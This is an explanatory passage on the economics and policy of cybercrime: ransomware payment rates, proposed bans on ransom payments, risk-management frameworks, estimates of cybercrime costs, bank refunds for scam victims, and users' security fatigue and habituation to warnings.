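Much of the gap between the Sophos and Chainalysis payment rates comes from the denominator. Sophos's rate covers only organizations whose data was encrypted. Out of every 100 attacked organizations in Sophos's count, 56 had data encrypted, and about 27 of those paid. If none of the other 44 paid, the payment rate for all attacks was 27 percent, almost the same as Chainalysis's figure. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 44 may have paid to keep stolen data private.

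This does not explain Coveware's low rate. Attackers had encrypted files in nearly nine out of ten of its cases in the third quarter of 2025, and still only 23 percent of victims paid. The difference probably lies in who the victims were, since Coveware's clients had hired a firm that argues openly against paying. Among the Dutch victims of 2019 to 2022, however, those who hired a response company paid more often than the others.

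S-RM, another firm that responds to attacks, reports a rate close to Coveware's. The median payments suggest how different the samples are:

| Source | Victims counted | Period | Share who paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own cases | Third quarter of 2025 | 23% | $140,000 |
| S-RM | Its own cases | 2025 | 24% | – |
| Chainalysis | Victims worldwide | 2025 | 28% | $59,565 |
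| Sophos | Surveyed organizations with encrypted data | Year before the 2026 survey | 48% | $769,000 |

The sources broadly agree that only about a quarter of all victims now pay, but they differ on the trend. Sophos's rate has stayed near 50 percent for four years. S-RM's rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Chainalysis's rate more than halved in one year, from 63.8 percent in 2024, a figure given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. A drop that steep is somewhat suspect, because the criminals are the source for claimed attacks, and invented victims make the payment rate look lower.

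Even the high starting point may partly reflect which victims were in Coveware's sample. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites a survey in which 96 percent of victims had not paid, while about two years later 85 percent of the victims in Coveware's cases paid. The long fall in Coveware's own cases is still good evidence of a change, because the same firm has counted them throughout.

### Why more victims refuse

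Better backups are one reason fewer victims pay ransoms. In Sophos's survey, 66 percent of organizations with encrypted data restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year. Since 48 percent paid, at least 14 percent must have used backups and also paid. Some of them probably paid because the attackers had also stolen data. S-RM confirmed data theft in 80 percent of its ransomware cases.

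Victims have also learned that they cannot rely on a gang's promise to delete stolen data. When police seized the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. Many lawyers and incident responders had advised paying because they assumed LockBit would delete the data to protect its reputation, but secret copies could not damage its reputation until the police found them.

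Coveware describes a similar failure in June 2026. A group called Icarus broke into Klue, a software supplier, and stole sales records belonging to many of Klue's customers. Somebody reportedly paid for the data to be deleted. A separate criminal group turned out to have kept the victims' names and samples of the data, so the customers still faced extortion.

Professional advice has changed as a result. Coveware reports that lawyers and other advisers increasingly treat not paying as the default when attackers have only stolen data, and that few lawyers still recommend paying to prevent a leak. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, so it has a commercial interest in discouraging payment. The LockBit evidence, however, comes independently from Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation and said publicly that it had found the data of victims who had paid.

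Other reasons for not paying have less to do with trust. Experts told The Record that paying can bring legal trouble and lead to another attack. Chainalysis adds that police have broken up several large gangs, and many of the smaller gangs that replaced them use badly made ransomware, so specialists can unlock the files without a key.

Some victims still pay large ransoms. In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment reported by Coveware halved to $150,000, but the average nearly tripled to $1.88 million. The average rose mainly because a group called Silent Ransom targeted prominent law firms. Its members telephoned staff while posing as IT support, and some went to offices in person and persuaded staff to give them access to a computer. A law firm facing the release of its clients' secrets may pay for a promise not to publish them, even if that promise is unreliable.

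### Attacks continued

So far, ransomware gangs seem to have attacked more as they earned less from each attack, perhaps because attacking has become cheaper. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime-prevention company, found that the average price of access to a hacked network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, a price at which a gang can afford many failed attacks.

Other gangs spend more on each attack and go after richer victims. A member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15 percent of a future ransom for access through a work computer. Coveware sees this as a response to shrinking profits, since large companies are often too well defended for cheaper methods to work.

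Victims have become less willing to treat the ransom as an ordinary expense, but they still have to budget for attacks, which do damage whether or not the victim pays. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the economy more than $2.5 billion. In Sophos's survey, the average cost of recovery rose by 11 percent to $1.7 million.

### The case for forbidding payment

Each ransom helps finance the next attack, which mostly harms people other than the victim who paid. If the average ransom is $200,000 and one victim in four pays, a gang takes in $50,000 per attack on average. If an attack costs the gang $20,000, ransomware is profitable as long as more than one victim in ten pays. A single company can't push the rate that low by refusing, so it may as well pay if that is cheaper than rebuilding. Because every victim can reason this way, the attacks continue, even though victims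 might all be better off if they all refused.

Economists call this a collective-action problem, and a ban is one way to solve it. Italy applied the same reasoning to kidnapping when it froze the assets of victims' families. Better backups can also help everyone, because fewer victims then need to pay. *On the Economics of Ransomware* shows in a numerical model that organizations can deter attackers by investing in backups together.

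Many people find the moral argument convincing too. In a 2024 poll by the British government, 68 percent agreed that it is wrong for a business to pay a ransom because the money could fund more crime. They were less certain when asked about particular businesses or reasons for paying. The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) includes the poll and also cites a survey in which 48 percent of businesses had a policy of not paying.

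### Sanctions, reporting duties and state bans

The United States has no general ban on ransom payments. The Biden administration decided against one in September 2022 but began reconsidering it the following year. *Ransomware*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, explains that the main legal obstacle to paying is the Treasury's sanctions list. The Treasury warned in advisories in 2020 and 2021 that it can penalize victims who pay a listed group even if they didn't know it was listed, though it counts prompt reporting to the police in their favor.

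After the United States sanctioned the leaders of the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, the group found it harder to collect ransoms, according to the Home Office. Some members then got around the sanctions by switching to ransomware made by other gangs, including LockBit, which made it harder for victims to know who would receive the money.

Australia still allows ransom payments unless sanctions forbid them. Since May 2025, however, businesses with an annual turnover above 3 million Australian dollars have had to report any ransom payment within 72 hours of making it.

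North Carolina and Florida have gone further and banned their own public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina's law covers state agencies, cities, counties, schools and public colleges. It also forbids them to communicate with the attackers and allows no exceptions, according to The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). Florida's ban took effect in July 2022, after its cities had made several six-figure payments, according to StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*. Ohio adopted a milder rule in 2025 that lets local governments pay only after public approval, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Ohio mandates local governments get public approval before paying ransomware*.

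There is little sign that the bans reduced attacks. *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports no clear decrease where governments had barred themselves from paying, but gives no figures. Its authors co-chair the Ransomware Task Force, a group of security experts and former officials.

Brett Callow, a ransomware analyst at the security company Emsisoft, thinks this proves less than it seems to, because a criminal in Russia may not know that a state has a ban, or even which state a victim is in. He told K-12 Dive that attackers would certainly notice a national ban. Two years earlier he had offered a less hopeful explanation, that gangs have a reason to keep attacking states with bans so that other states don't pass their own. Gangs could do the same to countries, at least for a while.

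State bans on paying ransoms can be worthwhile even if they don't deter attackers. They keep taxpayers' money from criminals, and North Carolina officials say their state's ban lets them concentrate on restoring services. Bans might also prevent many payments, since 72 percent of the state and local governments in Sophos's 2026 survey paid, the highest share of any sector.

### The British plan

On December 3, 2026, the British government announced that it would ban ransom payments by all public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says criminals will have less reason to attack organizations that cannot pay. The ban will also cover payments demanded over stolen data alone, and violators will face fines, according to BBC reporting cited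 by Zorz (2026) in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in a National Security Bill.

Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. Those outside the ban may still pay, but must tell the government within 24 hours of paying, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*.

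A stricter earlier version would have required victims outside the ban to tell the authorities before they paid. Officials would have offered advice and checked whether the money might go to a group under sanctions, in which case they could have blocked the payment. In 2025 the government committed to developing this scheme, but neither the announcement nor the minister's statement to Parliament mentioned it (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Without it, officials will learn about payments too late to stop them.

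In the consultation, only 36 percent of organizations supported applying the stricter scheme across the economy, compared with 64 percent of individuals, according to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). Support for the ban itself was higher, at 72 percent. These figures come from 233 people and organizations who chose to respond, so they are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

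Whether the ban deters attackers depends on whether they can tell which victims it covers. Some participants at a 2025 RUSI workshop said that most attackers are opportunists who don't pick out British victims, and that Britain probably accounts for less than a tenth of victims worldwide. Suppose the ban covers 5 percent of the victims of the gang in the earlier example, and all of them obey it. If the gang attacks at random, its average income per attack drops from $50,000 to $47,500, still well above the $20,000 each attack costs, so it has no reason to stop. If it can recognize the victims covered by the ban, it should leave them alone, because attacking them would cost the same and earn nothing.

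The government will tell infrastructure operators privately whether the ban covers them, but it will not publish a full list, for security reasons. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who cannot tell which victims it covers. This problem mainly concerns private infrastructure companies, because hospitals and schools are easy enough to identify.

### What a ban might cost

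The most serious objection to a ban on payments is the potential harm to patients. In June 2024 ransomware hit a company that ran pathology services for hospitals in London. By late September two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Paying might not have prevented this, but a hospital under a ban would not have that option. Daniel and colleagues warn that criminals might attack such services to see whether a government keeps its word.

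Exceptions for emergencies would weaken the ban. Attackers would target the organizations that could still pay, and every crisis would bring pressure for more exceptions. If victims had to apply for a waiver, many would not, because they usually want to settle quickly and quietly. In the British consultation, 43 percent of respondents supported exceptions and 40 percent opposed them.

A ban without exceptions might instead lead victims to pay secretly. Some respondents feared that companies would pay through entities abroad. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that a school might pay illegally through an incident-response firm and record the ransom as part of the firm's monthly fee. The gang would have chat logs proving the payment, he warned, and could demand more money to keep it secret.

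Daniel and colleagues accept that a ban could eventually reduce crime, but they want governments to spend several years preparing first. Their 16 steps include minimum security standards for critical services and a fund to help victims recover without paying. They also suggest a ban could start with public bodies, as Britain's will, and that it might encourage those bodies to prepare. Liska thinks preparation mostly requires money, which legislators are less eager to approve than a ban. Britain's announcement came with £90 million of support, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will still be allowed to pay ransoms.

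## How cybercrime became a business risk to be managed

A company that prepares for ransomware also has to prepare for false invoices, stolen passwords and factory fires. Many large organizations list such dangers in a risk register, along with how likely each one is thought to be, its estimated cost and who is responsible for managing it. Managers can avoid each risk, reduce it, pass it on to someone else (such as an insurer) or accept it. They cannot choose to catch the offender, because a company has no power to arrest anyone.

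### Few reports and fewer arrests

Only 10 to 12 percent of American cybercrime victims filed a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2016, according to the center's head. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, could not find the basis for this figure, but other estimates are similar. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at around 14 percent, and the rate for businesses seems to be between 10 and 18 percent.

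Companies are much more likely to tell their own boards about a breach than to tell anyone outside. In the British government's latest survey, 81 percent of businesses that had a breach informed their directors, while 40 percent reported their worst breach externally, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. Outsiders include banks and IT suppliers, so an even smaller share went to the police.

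Reporting a cybercrime rarely leads to an arrest. The American think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that police made about three arrests for every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI's center. If victims report 12 percent of crimes, then 100,000 crimes lead to 12,000 reports, about 36 arrests and even fewer convictions. The estimate is rough and old, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* similarly concluded in 2019 that "most cyber-criminals operate with impunity."

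### From card fraud to the boardroom

Banks were managing card fraud as a running cost long before most companies had a policy on hacking. They measure it against what customers spend. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide card fraud in 2023 at about 6.6 cents per $100.

At that rate, a hypothetical bank whose customers spend $10 billion a year loses $6.6 million to fraud. A stricter filter would halve the fraud and save $3.3 million, but it would also refuse $300 million of honest purchases. If the bank earns 1.5 percent on each purchase, it would lose $4.5 million in fees, so it keeps the looser filter and accepts the fraud. When fraud is measured as a share of spending, the bank's performance can improve even as total fraud grows. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that payment fraud doubled between 2012 and 2019 but fell slightly as a share of payments.

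The US government encouraged other industries to think the same way. In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to write voluntary security guidelines. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. It sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organization describes how well it performs each function now, decides how well it wants to perform it, and plans how to close the gap.

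Two of the five functions deal with attacks that have already succeeded. The framework lets each organization decide how much risk it can tolerate instead of setting a level of security that everyone must reach. Public-health agencies similarly aim for a "locally acceptable level" of disease. In 2024 NIST extended the framework from critical infrastructure to all organizations and added a sixth function, "govern", which makes cybersecurity part of senior managers' responsibility for risk in general.

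Many boards have not yet taken responsibility for cybersecurity. In the British survey, 72 percent of businesses called cybersecurity a high priority for senior management, but only 31 percent had a board member responsible for it, up from 27 percent a year earlier. A quarter had a formal plan for responding to an incident.

### The American disclosure rule

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, required listed companies to tell investors about cyber risk. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* describes the rule's two parts. Companies must explain in their annual reports how they manage the risk, including how the board oversees it. They must also disclose an incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding it is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

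The deadline is counted from when the company makes that decision, not from when it discovers the attack, though the SEC forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. Because the test concerns investors, an attack that badly hurts customers or suppliers may not qualify if it barely affects the company itself.

Criminals tried to use the rule before it took effect. In November 2023, BlackCat, the ransomware group whose affiliates the negotiator Angelo Martino secretly helped, complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the attack. The victim had not paid, and BlackCat was trying to pressure it.

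Five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal its incident-disclosure requirement, arguing that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the authorities, according to LexBlog. The SEC was already cutting back regulation. That June it dropped a proposal that would have made investment advisers and funds write cybersecurity policies and report incidents, CyberScoop reported. The SEC's page for the petition, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, was last updated in December 2025, and there is no sign that the agency has repealed the rule since.

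### How much security is worth buying

None of these rules tells a company how much to spend. The standard answer comes from two accounting professors, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They do for one company roughly what Becker did for a whole society, which is to look for the spending that minimizes the total cost:

total cost = S(z) · L + z

A company's expected loss from a breach is the chance of a breach, given what the company spends on security, multiplied by the loss the breach would cause. The best spending level is the point where one more dollar reduces that expected loss by exactly one dollar.

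Suppose a company has a 50 percent chance of losing $1 million, so its expected loss is $500,000. Suppose also that spending z dollars reduces the chance of a breach to

S(z) = 0.5 / (1 + z/100,000)

The first $100,000 then halves the risk, but it takes another $200,000 to halve it again. After z dollars of spending, one more dollar brings a benefit of 5 / (1 + z/100,000)² dollars. The best amount to spend is where this benefit falls to $1. That gives 1 + z/100,000 = √5 ≈ 2.236, so z is about $124,000.

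| Spending | Chance of breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $333,000 | $383,000 |
| $124,000 | 22% | $224,000 | $347,000 |
| $200,000 | 17% | $167,000 | $367,000 |
| $400,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |

If the figures are annual, a company that follows this advice will still suffer a breach about once every four or five years. A company that spends $400,000 is much safer, but its total cost is no lower than if it had spent nothing.

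Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad families of S(z), the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. In this example, the limit would be $184,000. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a guide to the model. Gordon and Loeb also found that a company should not necessarily focus its spending on its most vulnerable data, because that data may cost too much to protect.

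The ceiling depends on diminishing returns, and it may not hold when security works only as a complete package. If a $400,000 system would remove the risk entirely and anything cheaper would do nothing, the company in the example should buy the system, even though it costs 80 percent of the expected loss. Under some assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best amount to spend can approach 100 percent of the expected loss.

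Other assumptions matter more in practice. The model assumes a loss of $1 million is ten times as bad as a loss of $100,000, which is wrong if the larger loss would bankrupt the company. It treats the attacker as a fixed hazard, although ransomware gangs choose victims and change methods. It also needs a value for S(z), which companies rarely know. L includes only the company's own losses.

### What a typical incident costs

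Low spending on security may be sensible if incidents are cheap. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the think tank RAND, examined 12,000 incidents from a database compiled for insurers. A typical incident cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). Most cost less than 0.4 percent of the company's annual revenue. By comparison, shops lose about 1.3 percent of revenue to theft and other missing stock, and online fraud takes 0.9 percent, according to eWEEK.

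Romanosky concluded that companies lack a strong incentive to spend more and that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". The second conclusion follows only if companies bear most of the harm themselves. The cost of a typical incident is also a poor guide to the rare disasters that account for much of the total cost. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, the worst breach of the year cost the average business £3,550, excluding businesses that reported no cost. A few months later, one attack cost the British economy more than 500,000 times as much.

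Cybercrime can cost society far more than it earns the criminals. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), compared what criminals take with what everyone else spends because of them. Tax and welfare fraud, mostly a traditional crime now committed by computer, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Card fraud and similar crimes cost a few dollars, and crimes that exist only because of the internet cost tens of cents. But for that last group, defence and indirect costs together came to perhaps ten times what the criminals earned.

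Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found that about half of all property crime had moved online. Their advice had barely changed. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2019) in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals.

High spending on defence is not necessarily wasteful, because the defences may be what keeps losses low. But there is good reason to expect too little policing when each company manages its own risk. If one gang costs each of 10,000 companies $5,000 a year, a $10 million investigation that put it out of business would save them $50 million a year in total. Yet no single company would pay more than $5,000 a year to be rid of the gang. Each buys a better firewall instead, and the gang moves on to companies with weaker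 ones.

### Why the total is uncertain

The FBI (2026) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, about 20 times as many as in 2001. Reported losses were about $21 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. In Britain, 43 percent of businesses, or about 612,000, identified a breach or attack in the previous year, according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*. The British figure includes attempts that did no damage, so the two sources measure different things.

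People often scale up the FBI's loss figures to allow for victims who don't report. The Consumer Federation of America multiplied them by about seven and arrived at $148.2 billion for the United States in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Lukosiute and colleagues extrapolate from the FBI's 2024 figure to the whole world by assuming that losses elsewhere are in proportion to GDP. They get about $630 billion if victims report a tenth of losses, and $70 billion if they report nine-tenths. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it, which would make the $630 billion estimate too high.

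Surveying a random sample of people avoids this problem but creates another. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that a few people suffer most of the losses, so a handful of answers can determine the estimate. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that adds $50 to the average. Across 200 million adults, that one unchecked answer adds $10 billion to the estimated total. Exaggerated losses don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

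Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and built their own from a large British business survey, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. They put the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Defence makes up only about a fifth of their total. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2012 study, because that study's most lopsided ratio was for purely online crimes and the newer estimate includes all kinds of internet fraud.

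An interval that wide makes it hard to say whether a country spends too much or too little on fighting cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues wanted a baseline for judging how much AI adds to the problem. They concluded that researchers could not directly detect a gradual AI-driven increase in such data, although a 20 percent rise would mean another $100 billion a year.

### Jaguar Land Rover

On August 31, 2025, a cyberattack hit Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Motors. The company shut down its systems, and its factories stood idle for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades large cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations. It expected JLR to bear more than half the cost. Much of the rest fell on suppliers. Many were small firms left without orders, and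 some began to cut jobs.

These suppliers would have lost the money even if their own security had been perfect. JLR had no direct financial reason to count their losses when it decided how much to spend on its own security. In the Gordon–Loeb example, if a breach also cost other firms $1 million, the company would still spend $124,000 and accept a 22 percent chance of a breach. If it counted the other firms' losses as well as its own, it would spend about $216,000, which would cut that chance to 16 percent.

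In late September the British government guaranteed a commercial bank loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR, repayable over five years. The stated aim was to protect the supply chain. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if JLR repays, and the collapse of hundreds of suppliers might have cost far more. But the loan was for JLR, and suppliers had to rely on the company to pass the money on.

The guarantee also set an awkward precedent. A large manufacturer, unlike a small supplier, can now reasonably hope for state help after a bad enough attack, which weakens its reason to buy insurance or separate its factory systems from its office network. One rescue is not evidence that companies have become more careless, and few managers would choose five weeks without production. Still, the government took on part of a risk it had left the company to manage, without first setting the level of security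 it required.

### Making banks refund scam victims

A government can shift a loss to someone better placed to prevent it, instead of rescuing those who bear it. Britain has tried this with scams in which criminals trick people into making a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder who is owed money. Banks long treated these losses as the customer's because the customer had approved the payment. Under a voluntary code, refunds varied widely between banks. In 2022 one bank refunded about a tenth of the money its customers lost, while another refunded more than nine-tenths.

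Since October 7, 2024, payment firms have had to refund most individuals, small businesses and small charities, usually within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, which gave receiving banks a strong new reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money. Banks can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable, and the rule does not cover international transfers.

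The rule helped victims. In its first nine months, firms returned nearly nine-tenths of the money lost to scams it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, compared with about two-thirds of all such losses in 2023. Banks had warned that customers would become careless and that fraudsters would file false claims. The number of cases fell, so neither seems to have happened on a large scale.

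It is less clear whether the amount stolen has fallen. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 20 percent fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2 percent, to £451 million. The rule applied for less than three months of that year, although banks had been preparing for it. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by another 8 percent, while losses rose by 12 percent, to £257.5 million. If misplaced incentives were the main reason for these scams, losses should have dropped once banks had to pay. Based on these early figures, banks seem to have stopped many small scams but fewer large ones, such as fake investments.

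This may be because a bank gets involved late, when the victim already trusts the criminal and may ignore a warning or lie about what the payment is for. UK Finance says that about 70 percent of cases start online, often on social media, but the British rule doesn't require online platforms to contribute to refunds. European Union negotiators, by contrast, agreed in November 2025 that a platform should repay banks for refunds to fraud victims if it knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

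## Fatigue, resignation and habit among ordinary users

A bank customer who clicks past a fraud warning may be tired of warnings, may no longer notice them, or may think that nothing she does will help. Someone who sees only the click could mistake any of these for acceptance. Security fatigue is weariness with security demands that leads people to avoid decisions or take the easiest option. Habituation is an automatic weakening of the response to something seen repeatedly, and it can happen to a person who is neither tired nor cynical. Digital resignation is the belief that losing control over one's data is unwelcome but unavoidable.

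### Security fatigue

The idea of security fatigue comes mainly from 40 interviews by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They asked about online banking, shopping and security. They didn't ask about fatigue, but more than half of the participants brought it up in some form. "I don't pay any attention to those things anymore," one said, according to NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016).

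Participants also gave reasons for not bothering with security. Many did not think they were important enough to attack, and knew nobody who had been hacked. "If they want to steal my blueberry muffin recipe, they can go ahead," one person said, as quoted in Dark Reading's *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users*. Some thought security was the job of their bank or an online store. Others asked how they could protect their data when large organizations kept failing to.

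The interviews are good evidence that the feeling exists, but they cannot show how common it is. All the participants came from the Washington area or central Pennsylvania. According to eWeek, the interviews took place in early 2011, more than five years before the results came out. The evidence that weariness leads to risky behavior is also self-reported.

NIST's first recommendation was to give users fewer security decisions to make. Spam filters had already done this for email, which may be why spam wears people out less than passwords do.

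### Habituation to warnings

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation more directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They put 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and showed them images of security warnings and ordinary software. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as a warning was repeated. People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day, but only 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

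The researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, because lying in a scanner is not much like using a phone. Each weekday the students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Students saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of which involved dangerous permissions.

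The warning always looked the same for 55 of the students. The other 47 saw a warning whose colors, symbols or animations kept changing. At first, both groups refused 87 percent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, the students who saw the same warning each time refused 55 percent, and those who saw the changing one refused 76 percent.

Some of this decline could be sensible learning, since the students kept installing "dangerous" apps and nothing bad happened. But that was equally true of both groups, so it cannot easily explain the 21-percentage-point gap between them. The students also still cared about the dangerous permissions. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern at 6 out of 7 on average.

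Security warnings also compete for attention with everything else on the screen. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of some 40,000 Android users, who received nearly 26 notifications a day. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect.

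Browser records are more encouraging than laboratory studies. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published an analysis of more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing sites. They clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, but only 33 percent of Firefox's. Design probably explains part of the difference, though Firefox also remembered users' earlier exceptions, so it showed fewer repeat warnings. Most people evidently stop for a warning that is clear, rare and usually right.

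### When ignoring advice saves time

Browser certificate warnings rarely indicated a real threat. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the site the user requested, and most errors came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or did not match their names. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. He argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a reasonable choice, because following it is a greater burden on them than the attacks are.

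His main example is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He took an estimate that phishing catches 0.37 percent of users a year and assumed that each victim spends 10 hours sorting out the mess. Suppose that checking addresses takes a minute a day:

- Time lost to phishing: 0.0037 × 600 minutes ≈ 2.2 minutes per user per year
- Time spent on the advice: 365 × 1 minute = 365 minutes per user per year

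Even if it works perfectly, the advice therefore takes up 164 times as much of users' time as the attack. To break even, it would have to take no more than 0.36 seconds a day. Herley valued an hour of an American's time at $14.50, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day for 180 million people online is worth $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' clean-up time. He estimated that victims lost another $60 million to phishing, or 33 cents per online user, which banks usually refunded.

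The argument depends heavily on figures that are now old. The $21 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025 comes to about $78 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. At Herley's hourly rate, it would be worth each adult spending up to 53 seconds a day to prevent all of these losses. The comparison is inexact because the FBI's total includes losses by companies and investment scams that checking addresses would not stop. Still, it suggests that the case for ignoring all advice is much weaker than it was.

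Refunds also have limits. American rules cap a customer's liability for transfers made without their permission, often at $50, but generally don't protect people who are tricked into sending the money themselves. An average loss of a few dollars a year is little comfort to someone who loses a pension. The risk of a ruinous loss is also why people pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss.

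Herley wanted experts to drop outdated security rules, rank the rest and aim training at the people most at risk. Employers have mostly continued to train everyone, with poor results. In a trial published in 2025, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system. Employees who clicked a bad link got one of several kinds of training or, in a control group, none. The trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones.

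One reason was that hardly anybody read the material. Most people spent less than a minute on the training page, and many closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive lesson did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An employer that pays for such training can show that it trained its staff, but it gets very little protection.

### Digital resignation

Most research on resignation concerns companies that collect personal data, not criminals who steal it. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) tested marketers' claim that Americans knowingly trade their data for discounts. It counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little of it. Interviewers mixed these two statements in among others. *Americans Cannot Consent to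 Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with a survey from 2022.

| | 2015 report | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,506 | 2,014 |
| Want control | 84% | 91% |
| Have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Agree with both ("resigned") | 58% | 74% |
| Overlap expected if the answers were unrelated | 55% | 72% |

Resignation seems to have grown, but part of the increase may come from a change in survey method. The first survey was by telephone and asked whether people had "come to accept" having little control. The second was mostly online and said "come to believe", which is easier to agree with. The overlap is also barely larger than chance would produce (last row, calculated from the two above it), so "resigned" may describe two widespread opinions that many people happen to hold at once, rather than a distinct state of mind.

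It is also unclear how much resignation affects what people do. In the 2015 survey, 43 percent said they would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts. Of these, 57 percent were resigned, almost the same share as in the whole sample, and the researchers found no correlation between resignation and accepting the offer. Believing that such trades are fair did predict acceptance. In the 2022 survey, there was a modest link between resignation and acceptance. Of those who accepted a similar offer, 81 percent were resigned, which implies about 68 percent among everyone else.

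The surveys do show that accepting an offer is poor evidence of approval. In 2015, 40 percent of the people who took the supermarket deal disagreed that a store may use what it knows about them to build a picture of them, even to improve its service.

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) call resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it. Using the term "privacy policy" may be one such practice. Only 44 percent of Americans in the 2022 survey knew that a site with such a policy may still share their information without permission. Someone who reads one and finds that it permits nearly everything could reasonably decide not to bother with the next. In 2015, people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. That finding fits the argument but does not show that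 companies intend the effect, and nobody seems to have tested whether people regain hope when the practices change.

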